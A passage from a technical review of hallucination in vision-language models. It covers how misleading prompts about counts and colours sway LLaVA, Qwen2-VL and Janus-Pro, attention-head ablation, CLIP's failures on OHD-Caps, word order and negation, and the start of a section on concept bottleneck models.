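Rudman and colleagues suggest that models accept the wrong number when they are unsure of their own count. When asked the plain question, models gave the right number a high probability for up to four objects. From five objects on, its probability fell and the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rose. The correlation between these probabilities and agreement with the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Squaring these correlations shows that confidence accounts for 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation. The paper doesn't specify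 which probability it used. A positive correlation supports the explanation if the paper used the probability of the prompted number, but contradicts it if the paper used the probability of the true number.

Pictures with many objects also differ from pictures with few in more than the model's confidence. A model can give a correct first answer without being able to count the objects reliably. LLaVA-OneVision was right about only 48% of the pictures with seven objects, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

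Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, provide stronger evidence because they varied the difficulty of the image and the text separately. They gave six LLaVA and Qwen models pictures of coloured shapes, each with a text that implied a different colour. To make an image harder, they shrank the shape or partly hid it. To make a text harder, they replaced "The square is blue" with a statement that the square shares its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings. They then measured the entropy of the model's answer from the image alone, Hᵥ, and from the text alone, Hₜ. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. The relative uncertainty of the text is

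ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

If Hₜ is 0.2 and Hᵥ is 1.0, ΔH is −1.33, so the model is much more confident in the text's answer. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose, but the models switched from text to image at different values of ΔH. At equal uncertainty, the Qwen models favoured the image, while the LLaVA models were neutral or favoured the text. A model's choice therefore depends both on its relative confidence and on a more lasting preference that varies between models.

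### Removing attention heads

To find out how the wrong number reaches the answer, Rudman and colleagues disabled individual attention heads. Their method, mean ablation, works like this for a head with output vectors H₁ to H_T at the T positions:

1. Run the model on the misleading prompt and record the head's output at every position.
2. Calculate the average, μ = (1/T) · Σ Hₜ.
3. Replace the output at every position with μ and let the rest of the model continue as usual.
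4. Check whether the response changes from the prompted count to the true one.

If the head's outputs at three positions were 2, 4 and 9 (real outputs are long vectors), all three would become their mean, 5. The head still contributes its average output, but it can no longer pass on anything specific to one position, such as the number in the prompt.

Removing the single most influential head corrected 49.0% of the hallucinated counts in LLaVA-OneVision, 38.9% in Qwen2-VL and 31.2% in Janus-Pro. Rudman and colleagues then removed several of the top heads together and kept the group size that worked best, which was three for Qwen2-VL and ten for the other two models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

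| Responses (%) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted count, unchanged model | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Prompted count, random heads removed | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Prompted count, selected heads removed | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True count, unchanged model | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True count, random heads removed | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| True count, selected heads removed | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

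In many cases where the models described the wrong count, the true one was evidently available inside them. But removing the heads didn't always make the models state it. The share of responses that gave neither count rose from 6% to 26% for Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 19% for Janus-Pro. When Rudman and colleagues removed ten heads from Qwen2-VL instead of three, the share of corrected responses dropped from 67.1% to 3.4%, probably because some of the extra heads are needed to generate text in general.

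They interpret the selected heads as a route by which models copy from the prompt. But the heads may carry any number in the prompt, true or false, and a model without access to the "4" can't repeat it. The checks for side effects don't rule this out, because their prompts contain no numbers. Accuracy on the plain counting question changed by about one point for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by 4.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision. When asked to repeat a sentence about an object, the models still did so correctly in 96–100% of cases.

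When the prompt stated the right number, removing the heads reduced the probability of that number as a written-out word by 18% in LLaVA-OneVision and 32.6% in Qwen2-VL, though the probability of the digit rose by 13.6% in Qwen2-VL. This suggests that the heads also help to transmit correct numbers. A model judging whether an image shows "four flowers" has to read the "four" before it can check it, so removing these heads could make its judgments worse.

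### Why the heads point to the language model

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are both built on the language model Qwen2, but they have different image networks and connect them to Qwen2 in different ways. Their two most influential heads are the same, numbers 3 and 6 in the first layer, and they share five of their top ten. Qwen2 has hundreds of heads, so two random lists of ten would usually have none in common. If the copying came from the image networks or the connecting layers, there would be little reason to expect the same heads in both models, so it more likely comes from Qwen2.

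Rudman and colleagues didn't test Qwen2 without images, which would have been a more direct check. Training on images may also have led both models to use the same heads in a new way. The attention patterns are inconclusive, because the top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, while the one in Janus-Pro, which has a different language model, attends mostly to the image.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*. They gave five models the same image with two questions, one neutral and one with a false premise. Then they copied one attention head's output from the neutral run into the misleading one and measured how much this shifted the model from the false answer toward the true one. They found some heads that promote the false answer and others that counteract it. The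 promoting heads had about 1.5 times as much total influence, while the counteracting influence was concentrated in fewer heads.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the promoting heads, false answers about objects fell from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 30.5% to 25.9% in the newer Qwen3-VL. False answers about attributes fell from 65.4% to 33.0% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 55.7% to 44.3% in Qwen3-VL. These results support the general claim that particular heads cause models to follow the prompt, but the effects are smaller than those on counts.

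They also found the heads in middle and deep layers, whereas many of the heads Rudman and colleagues found are in the first layer. The two results could both hold if a model processes the false detail in early layers and compares it with the image in later ones, but neither group tested that.

Other work links selected heads to related conflicts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined cases where the colour in an image differs from the colour a model has learned to expect. Removing selected heads changed 68–85% of the answers that matched the expected colour, but only 1–8% of those that matched the image. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that removing such heads in medical models reduced later layers' attention to text that contradicted the image.

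### The same heads and wrong colours

Rudman and colleagues also ran the test on colour. The plain question was "What color is the banana in the image?", and a misleading prompt was "Describe the purple banana". The wrong colours were one to three steps away from the right one, so for a red object they were orange, yellow and green. The researchers removed the same heads they had selected on counts and selected no new ones for colour.

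| Responses (%) | LLaVA-OneVision before | after | Qwen2-VL before | after | Janus-Pro before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour from the prompt | 99.0 | 4.8 | 79.7 | 20.3 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Correct colour | 1.0 | 79.2 | 20.3 | 70.1 | 14.8 | 45.1 |
| No colour mentioned | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 10.3 |

The heads evidently carry more than numbers, although nearly half of Janus-Pro's responses still gave the wrong colour after removal. The results before removal also count against the idea that low visual confidence is the main cause. A banana's colour is usually easy to see, yet LLaVA-OneVision repeated the prompt's wrong colour almost every time. The language prior can't explain this either, because bananas are rarely purple in photographs or text.

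Removing the heads affected the models differently. Janus-Pro became less likely to copy the form of the prompt. The prompts in the counting test always gave the number as a digit. Before the removal, 44% of Janus-Pro's numerical answers also used a digit, and nearly all of those were wrong. Afterwards, only 3% used a digit. The model's attention to the image increased by at most 4 percentage points in any layer.

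In LLaVA-OneVision, copying of every kind became rarer and attention to the image rose by up to 12 points, which may explain its better plain counting. (More attention doesn't guarantee a better answer, since LLaVA-1.5 attended to the image more when it was wrong on POPE.)

Qwen2-VL more often kept the prompt's form but corrected its content, writing "the yellow banana" instead of "the purple banana". Responses in the prompt's form, right or wrong, rose from 40% to 54%. In Rudman and colleagues' results, the share of its numerical answers that used digits fell from 28% to 5%, which doesn't support their suggestion that the model also keeps the prompt's form when it corrects a count.

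### An instruction is not a question

A model can follow the instruction "Describe the four flowers" without judging whether there are four, whereas answering "Are there four flowers?" requires that judgement and makes "no" a natural answer. An interpreter normally receives the question, so the 80–90% agreement with wrong counts isn't an estimate of its false acceptance rate.

The failures may also have different causes. After Rudman and colleagues removed the heads, accuracy on POPE stayed at 89.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and rose by only one point for the other two models. If the same heads caused most false acceptances on POPE, accuracy should have risen more. But POPE asks about whole objects, so this doesn't show how removing the heads would affect answers to yes-or-no questions about counts.

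Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, traced the tendency to answer "yes" to a different part of the network. In layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5, they removed all attention to the system tokens, which come before the image and carry little information about the task. They divided this attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. For example, shares of 0.7 for the system tokens, 0.2 for the image and 0.1 for the question would become 0, 0.67 and 0.33.

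On Winoground, this lowered the yes-rate from 95.4% to 75.4% and raised the share of question pairs with two correct answers from 7.4% to 19.5%. It barely helped when the answer was "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no". The effect also depends on the model, as accuracy changed by no more than half a percent in Qwen2-VL and the gains were inconsistent in the larger LLaVA-1.5. A late-layer bias specific to "yes" looks different from copying through early heads, but nobody seems to have tested both interventions on the same model, so the distinction is tentative.

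Direct tests of false counts in yes-or-no questions are rare. *CounterCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, leaves such questions out because models tend to answer "yes". *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes them for crowded pictures, for example "Are there 20 cranes in the image?" when there are 18. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 67.2%, against 23.8% when models had to give the exact number. That average combines true and false counts, so it doesn't show how often models accepted a false one. Reasoning before answering reduced accuracy on the counting questions, for example from 69.3% to 61.8% for Qwen3.5-27B.

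Models can also err in the opposite direction, by making false rejections. In *MIHBench* (2025), which asks about several images at once, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to only 10.5% of the counting questions. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "no" to 82% of the questions where "yes" was right, and "yes" to about 3% of those where "no" was right.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, estimated the effect of false colours more directly. They asked three small models questions such as "Is the jacket red?" about objects of another colour. False acceptance rates were 31.6% for InternVL3.5-4B, 33.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 47.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These rates are far too high for a reliable interpreter but well below the 80–99% for the colour instructions, although the models and pictures differ. Rates for false materials were lower, at 15.7–25.8%. Some of the errors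 come from incorrect labels. The rate for "steel" fell from 45.5% to 4.5% after the pictures counted as errors were checked.

The same experiment tested whether the language prior causes these false acceptances. Each model also answered the questions with a plain grey image in place of the real one, and the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits measured the prior. This difference barely predicted which questions the model would get wrong (correlations of 0.07–0.18). The difference with the real image predicted errors much better (0.76–0.84). That correlation is necessarily high because the sign of the difference determines the answer, so it is not evidence that poor vision causes the errors.

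The prior is still somewhat relevant, since colour words with a stronger lean towards "yes" on the grey image also had higher false acceptance rates (a correlation of 0.42). Subtracting part of that lean reduced false acceptances for colours by 11–17 points but raised accuracy by only 1–3 points, so again much of the effect was the same as that of a stricter cut-off.

Larger models vary widely too. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), six recent models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed false text about unusual pictures in 14–92% of cases. Even correct text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%, although it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.6% to 29.3%.

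An interpreter can check a description such as "four flowers" without showing the model the number, by asking "How many flowers are there?" and letting a program compare the answer with four. The three models in the counting test answered such questions correctly for 77–80% of all the pictures. *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) adds a consistency check by turning the model's count into a second question, such as "Are there five books?" If the model counted five books and then answers "no", its verdict deserves little trust.

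For "a purple banana", the interpreter can first ask the model whether there is a banana and then what colour it is. This is harder with "a bird with a hooked bill", because the model might describe the bill as "curved" or "sharp", and a further step would be needed to decide whether that counts as hooked.

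## Contrastive encoders on a similar test: OHD-Caps

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that built LLaVA) tested CLIP, a contrastive encoder, with a benchmark called OHD-Caps. For most images, CLIP scored at least one altered caption above the correct one. Errors such as reporting a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none may therefore not come only from what the language models inside generative models have learned.

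### One correct caption and 27 altered ones

OHD-Caps has 1,500 test images, a third each from COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. The NoCaps images show kinds of object that COCO doesn't label. The altered captions for an image come about like this:

1. A segmentation program lists the objects in the image.
2. The benchmark picks nine absent objects, three for each of POPE's settings (random, popular and adversarial).
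3. GPT-4 inserts one, two or all three objects of a group into the correct caption. Each group allows seven combinations, which gives 21 captions.
4. GPT-4 removes one or two of three objects that are in the image, which gives six more captions. If the correct caption doesn't mention the object, GPT-4 changes some other detail, such as a colour.

The encoder scores all 28 captions for an image and succeeds only if the correct one gets the highest score. An encoder that scored at random would succeed on about one image in 28, or 3.6%.

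| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% |
| NegCLIP | 28.6% |
| SigLIP, two larger versions | 39.2% and 39.6% |
| BLIP-2, matching head | 48.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 after training on altered captions | 82.5% |

NegCLIP is CLIP with extra training on captions whose phrases have swapped places. BLIP-2's matching head, unlike a contrastive encoder, processes the image and the text together, and it returns a score instead of words. Liu and colleagues didn't run LLaVA on these captions.

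An accuracy of 19% understates how often the encoder gets a comparison right, because one mistake in 27 comparisons is enough to fail an image. If the comparisons were independent, an encoder that got each one right 94% of the time would pass only 19% of the images. They aren't independent, since the correct caption's score is used in all of them, and the true accuracy per comparison may well be lower than 94%. The 19% figure isn't comparable with an accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%.

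Some of the altered captions are also still true. If GPT-4 removes the dog from "a man and a dog on a beach", the caption still fits the picture but is less complete. An encoder that scores it highest is marked wrong on that image without having hallucinated anything. This can affect at most six of the 27 captions, since the other 21 all mention something that should be absent from the image.

### Easy negatives

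Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's errors to its training. CLIP learns by scoring an image's own caption above the captions of other images in the same batch. If the image shows a tennis match, the other captions might be about a pizza, a train and a bathroom. CLIP can reject all of them by recognizing tennis, so it doesn't have to check whether there is a chair beside the court.

An earlier experiment supports this account. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30K, turning "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the". Most models still matched captions to images nearly as well as before. Contrastive training rewards the same kind of matching, so a model can do well in training without learning how the parts of a caption relate to each other.

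To make the task harder, Liu and colleagues added altered captions to the training. For an image vector I and its correct caption T⁺, the image side of the loss is

L = −log [ exp(I · T⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(I · T / τ) ]

The sum runs over the correct caption, the captions of other images and a new element, the altered captions of the same image. The constant τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is now low only if the correct caption clearly outscores captions that differ from it by a single object. Two smaller terms raise the loss when the score gap falls below a minimum, either between correct and incorrect captions or between altered captions, which are partly right, and the captions of other images.

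Training on 16,000 images raised CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 14.3% to 82.5%. Without the two smaller loss terms, it still reached 80.1%, so the altered captions account for nearly all of the gain. The model reached 82.0% on the NoCaps images, although the training images came only from COCO and Flickr30K. Its average accuracy on ordinary classification tasks hardly changed, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

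However, the improvement came suspiciously fast, with training on just 160 images raising the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 from about 20% to about 60%. Perhaps the encoder already had much of the information and only needed to learn to use it. But GPT-4 wrote the altered captions for both training and testing, so the encoder may also have learned how GPT-4's edits differ from original captions. The NoCaps result shows that the improvement carries over to new objects, but not whether it would carry over to captions from another source.

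### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang (2025) argue in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* that CLIP's image vector contains much of the necessary information even without this training. They attribute the problem to reducing a whole sentence to one score.

Their example is a photograph of a lady and two children playing in the street with a tennis racquet. The original CLIP chose a caption that describes all of this but adds a car and a chair. After training on OHD-Caps, CLIP chose one about a lady and two dogs in the park with a frisbee. Oh and Hwang observed more generally that the original CLIP tended to accept extra objects, while the retrained one tended to accept changed ones.

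Their alternative, F-CLIPScore, uses a parser to find the nouns n₁ to n_N in a sentence s. It scores each noun against the image by itself and averages all the scores:

F-CLIPScore(s) = [ CLIPScore(s) + Σ CLIPScore(nᵢ) ] / (N + 1)

In an invented example, the correct caption, "a lady and two children with a racquet", scores 0.30 and its nouns score 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25, for an average of 0.253. The caption that also mentions a car and a chair scores 0.31 as a sentence, but "car" scores 0.18 and "chair" 0.17, which lowers its average to 0.228, so the correct caption now scores higher.

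This change raised the accuracy of untrained CLIP ViT-L from 22.6% to 62.2% on the COCO part of OHD-Caps, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. The image vectors stayed the same, so they must contain more information about the objects than the sentence scores reflect, unless the gain comes from the text alone.

Some of the advantage probably comes from the text. In the example, a single noun usually scores lower than a full sentence, so adding a noun tends to lower the average even if the noun fits the image. Adding "street" with a score of 0.22 would lower the average from 0.253 to 0.246 if the sentence score stayed the same. F-CLIPScore may therefore favour captions with few nouns, and 21 of the 27 altered captions have extra nouns. This preference can't easily explain the whole gain, because it would also favour the captions from which GPT-4 had removed an object, and the correct caption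 has to beat those too. Repeating the test with mismatched images would show how much of the gain depends on the picture, but Oh and Hwang don't report doing this.

Training on altered captions still helps much more. When Oh and Hwang repeated this training, CLIP ViT-L reached 84.0–89.2% on the benchmark's three parts with its ordinary sentence score.

### The retrained encoder inside LLaVA

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so errors in that encoder could cause some of LLaVA's hallucinations. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch twice, once with the original encoder and once with theirs. Oh and Hwang object that the new encoder sometimes made results worse, citing a fall in accuracy from 85.4% to 81.2% on POPE questions about COCO images.

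The figure of 81.2% is probably a misprint, because the precision (90.9%), recall (85.1%) and yes-rate (46.9%) in the same column imply an accuracy of about 88% when half of the objects are present. A second version of LLaVA, trained by adjusting only a small number of added weights, improved from 85.7% to 88.3%. On the other two image collections, the accuracy of both versions rose by about five to eight points.

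The precision and recall show that false acceptances on the COCO images fell from about 20% of the absent objects to about 9%, while false rejections rose from 8% to 15% of the present ones. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a stricter cut-off, as in several of the corrections to LLaVA described earlier, but overall accuracy rose too. Because LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text network, the higher accuracy is good evidence that the training improved the image features and did more than teach CLIP to spot GPT-4's edits.

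Other work also attributes part of the problem to the image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used pairs of images that CLIP's encoder barely distinguishes to find questions that generative models get wrong. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, attached the same text decoder to different CLIP encoders. Switching to an encoder of about the same size that divides the image into finer patches reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 17.9% to 14.7%. In their tests, adding a contrastive loss to the training made little difference, and the text-generation loss had the most influence.

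Oh and Hwang cite their own experiment as evidence against blaming the encoder. When they used F-CLIPScore to discard the worst 30% of LLaVA's first-stage training data, accuracy on POPE rose from 50.6% to 55.5%. This gain may be luck, because both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and discarding 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the data left accuracy between 50.1% and 51.8%.

### CLIP and LLaVA on the objects in POPE

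Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA, a generative model, and CLIP, a contrastive encoder, on objects from POPE. LLaVA answered the usual yes-or-no questions. CLIP was given one true and one false sentence for each image, such as "There is a dog in the image" and "There is a giraffe in the image", and had to score the true one higher.

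When the absent objects were chosen at random, CLIP was right in 83.3% of cases and LLaVA-13B in 91.3%. Jing and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's later training makes up for some of CLIP's errors. That may be true, but the two tasks differ in difficulty.

In a forced choice, CLIP only has to rank two sentences for the same image. If a dark photograph lowers both scores, the order stays the same. A yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off that works for every image and every object. Guessing gives 50% in both tasks, but the same ability to tell present from absent objects gives a higher accuracy in the forced choice. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, allows a rough conversion. Suppose that the scores of present and absent objects follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

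forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

best yes-or-no accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 86.0% in the forced choice implies that d is about 1.53, which corresponds to 78% on yes-or-no questions. The table applies this conversion to CLIP's results.

| Absent objects | CLIP, forced choice | CLIP, estimated yes or no | LLaVA-7B, yes or no | LLaVA-13B, yes or no |
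|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% | 75% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Popular | 87.3% | 79% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 86.0% | 78% | 85.1% | 84.3% |

CLIP's raw scores are higher than those of both LLaVA models on plausible absent objects (the adversarial setting), but after the conversion they are lower in every setting. The estimates depend on the assumption about the bell curves, but they show that CLIP's raw lead could easily come from its easier task.

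The trend within each column is more informative because the task stays the same. LLaVA-13B scores seven points lower with plausible objects than with random ones, while CLIP scores slightly higher. (CLIP's gain may be noise, since random objects ought to be the easiest.) This fits the idea that expectations about what belongs in a scene mislead the generative model more than the contrastive encoder.

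Jing and colleagues also gave LLaVA's language model a written list of the objects in place of the image. It answered 99.3–100% of the questions correctly in all three settings, and they conclude that the language model isn't the source of the errors. The result shows that plausibility has almost no effect when the evidence is unambiguous. But a language prior matters most when the evidence is weak, as when an object in an image is blurred or partly hidden, so a test with a written list could miss errors that the prior causes.

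A second comparison tested attributes and relations, with questions like "Is the dog red in the image?" CLIP's forced-choice accuracy was 61.6% for attributes and 60.2% for relations. LLaVA-7B scored 64.7% and 67.6%, but LLaVA-13B scored only 56.0% and 56.4%. If half of the questions had the answer "no", LLaVA-13B's accuracy and F1 imply that it accepted about 85% of the false attributes and relations and rejected almost none of the true ones. A forced-choice test would not reveal such a bias towards "yes".

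### The same image encoder in both models

A fairer comparison uses the same items and image encoder for both models and takes a score from each. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP ViT-L/14 with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with its weights unchanged. They scored CLIP by cosine similarity and LLaVA by VQAScore, the probability of answering "Yes".

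| Test | Chance | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (What'sUp, both images correct) | 25.0 | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| On or under (What'sUp, both images correct) | 25.0 | 23.3 | 52.4 |
| Fine visual details (MMVP, both captions correct) | 25.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Correct or slightly altered caption (SugarCrepe) | 50.0 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| Single pairs of image and text (SeeTrue, area under the ROC curve) | 50.0 | 63.0 | 76.0 |

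What'sUp shows the same objects in different positions, such as a mug to the left of a plate in one image and to the right in another. CLIP almost always chose the same caption for both images, so it scored far below chance. SeeTrue is closest to an interpreter's work because each item pairs one image with one text. Its metric, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain CLIP's weaker result there.

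LLaVA can't have obtained the positions of the mug and the plate from anywhere except CLIP's image network. The information must therefore be in the network's output, and CLIP's own score fails to use it. This supports Oh and Hwang on the general point, though on different tasks. To find out what makes the difference, Li and colleagues ran a series of experiments on the left-or-right test:

- Training CLIP on LLaVA's data left its score at 1.9. Adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped lowered it to 1.0.
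- A version of LLaVA that received only CLIP's single summary vector, without the patches, scored 8.7, compared with 68.9 for an otherwise similar version with the patches.
- CLIP with access to the patches and their positions rose to 22.3, still slightly below chance.
- Replacing CLIP's text network in that version with a stronger one, made from the language model Llama 3, lowered the score to 10.7.
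- A version of LLaVA converted into an encoder, which compares vectors by cosine similarity as CLIP does, scored 95.1. When it processed the image without a question, it scored 0.0.

The last experiment shows that it matters whether the text can influence which parts of the image enter the vector, and that comparing vectors isn't a weakness in itself. CLIP's image vector is the same for every description, so the text has no such influence. Li and colleagues tested only models built on one CLIP encoder, and they don't claim that generative models are always better.

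### Word order, attributes and added details

CLIP also has trouble with how the words of a description fit together, as its low scores on Winoground showed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark for this, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 items. Each item in its first two parts has an image and two captions:

- The attribution part swaps properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right in 62% of cases, compared with 88% for BLIP.
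- The relation part swaps the objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right in 56% of cases for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

Guessing gives 50% in both parts. In a language-bottleneck classifier, CLIP may therefore hardly distinguish "a white bird with a black bill" from "a black bird with a white bill". The classifier might accept nearly the same birds for both descriptions, even though a reader would take them for opposites.

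The third part of ARO contains the scrambled captions that BLIP almost always rejected even without the picture. CLIP can't use that shortcut, so this part is better for studying CLIP's sensitivity to word order than for comparing the two kinds of model.

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests for a different error, in which adding a wrong detail to a correct description raises its score. It starts with a short correct description, such as "a log", and adds one plausible but wrong detail, such as "and zebras", which should lower the score. On 509 human-checked items from COCO, CLIP scored the correct short description higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 40.2% when the wrong detail was an object and 27.8% when it was a relation.

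This resembles OHD-Caps with a single competitor, so the result no longer depends on getting all 27 comparisons right. It doesn't show whether CLIP responds to the particular detail or gives longer descriptions higher scores in general, since both would lower the figure. In either case, a search that compares raw similarities could replace "a bird with a hooked bill" with "a bird with a hooked bill and a red crest" even though none of the examples has a crest.

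Training helps here too. Kargi and colleagues trained CLIP to score each part of a caption above a slightly altered version of that part, for example "brown horse" above "white horse". The correct short description then scored above the wrong one in 76.4% of cases. A preference for short text can't fully explain this, because the retrained model also ranked a longer correct description first, the short one second and the wrong one last in 58.2% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random ordering. Average accuracy on ordinary classification fell from 63.6% to 59.9%.

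### Negation

CLIP does worst when a description states what is absent. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, the four-caption test described earlier. On pictures from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

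A score so far below the 25% expected from guessing requires a systematic mistake. For example, one picture shows a motorbike and no person. The correct caption is "There is no person in this image", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not feature a motorbike". If CLIP largely ignores "no" and "not", it treats these captions as "person" and "motorbike" and picks the second because it matches the picture better, even though that caption denies the most obvious object there. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for statements such as "a dog" and "no dog" largely overlap, which supports this explanation.

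A CLIP-based classifier given the description "a bird without a crest" would therefore probably give high scores to birds with crests. Larger versions of CLIP and newer encoders such as SigLIP did no better on the benchmark. Training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's overall accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%, which is still low for four options. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved despite several such attempts.

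LLaVA did clearly better on the same questions, even though it uses CLIP's image network. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that its language model learned about negation from ordinary text, whereas the captions used to train CLIP rarely mention what is missing. The format also favoured LLaVA, because its prompt contained all four captions, so it could compare them directly, while CLIP scored each one separately. However, the earlier results for Qwen3.5-27B showed that VQAScore can handle most negated captions without this advantage.

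Generative models have this problem too. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose.

### The two kinds of interpreter side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Most of the figures for generative models come from LLaVA-1.5, which is now old, and the figures in the two columns often come from different tests.

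| | Contrastive encoder | Generative multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of output | A similarity score | A generated word, or the probability of a word or text |
| Need for a threshold | Always, for a verdict on a single image | None for the generated word; a tuned threshold on the probability can be more accurate |
| Effect of added words | A wrong detail raises CLIP's score in about two thirds of cases (Kargi and colleagues) | No evidence from the same test; false statements in the prompt mislead many models |
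| Plausible absent objects | CLIP does no worse than with random ones in a forced choice (Jing and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 accepts 12.1% of them, against 2.9% of random ones |
| Presuppositions | No evidence | LLaVA-1.5 resists only 6.3% of false ones; several closed models also make such errors |
| Word order and attributes | CLIP is close to chance on ARO | Better than CLIP with the same image encoder, but uneven |
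| Negation | CLIP almost ignores it | Weaker than on affirmative questions, but much better than CLIP |
| Cost for 1,000 images and 100 descriptions | 1,100 runs of an encoder, then 100,000 very cheap comparisons | 100,000 runs of a large model |

CLIP needs less computation than a generative model because it computes one vector for each image and each description before comparing them, and can reuse those vectors in any combination. A generative model has to process every combination separately. A system could use CLIP to select the most promising images and have a generative model judge only those. But it would lose any fitting image that CLIP discards, and CLIP might discard most of them when the description contains a negation.

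No study seems to have tested CLIP on presuppositions. CLIP receives a statement instead of a question, so "What colour is the chair?" has no direct equivalent. A test could show it a picture without a cap and compare its scores for "the cap has a red logo" and "there is a cap, and it has a red logo". If CLIP treats a description mainly as a collection of words, as the ARO results suggest, the two scores should be nearly the same.

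## LLaVA as a labeller of concepts

The comparisons between CLIP and LLaVA so far come mostly from benchmarks built to expose errors. Researchers also use both models for the routine task of labelling images. The model decides which of a fixed list of short descriptions, called concepts, fit each of thousands of images, and another classifier learns from these labels.

That classifier is usually a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 and that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey in *What's in the Bottle?* It works in two steps:

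1. A concept extractor, usually a neural network, turns an image into scores c₁ to c_k, one for each named concept, such as "hooked bill".
2. A simple layer, usually a linear one, computes a score for every class y and picks the class with the highest score:

s_y = Σⱼ w_{y,j} · cⱼ + b_y

Suppose a photograph of an osprey scores 0.9 for "hooked bill", 0.8 for "white belly" and 0.1 for "webbed feet". If the weights for the class "osprey" are 2, 1 and −1.5, and b is zero, the class scores 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.15, or 2.45. A reader can see that the bill contributed most. A reader who notices a wrong concept score can also correct it and rerun the prediction, which is called an intervention.

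A CBM has a long, fixed list of concepts and learns how to weight them, unlike a language-bottleneck classifier. Training its concept extractor normally requires experts to judge every concept in every image, which takes more than half a million verdicts for a commonly used set of 4,800 bird photographs and 112 concepts. Many recent systems take the verdicts from a pretrained model instead, and the extractor learns to imitate them, including the wrong ones.

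### Three labellers against experts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares such verdicts with expert labels on three image collections. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with a coloured object (42 concepts), CelebA contains photographs of celebrities (39 concepts, with gender as the class to predict), and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species (112 concepts).

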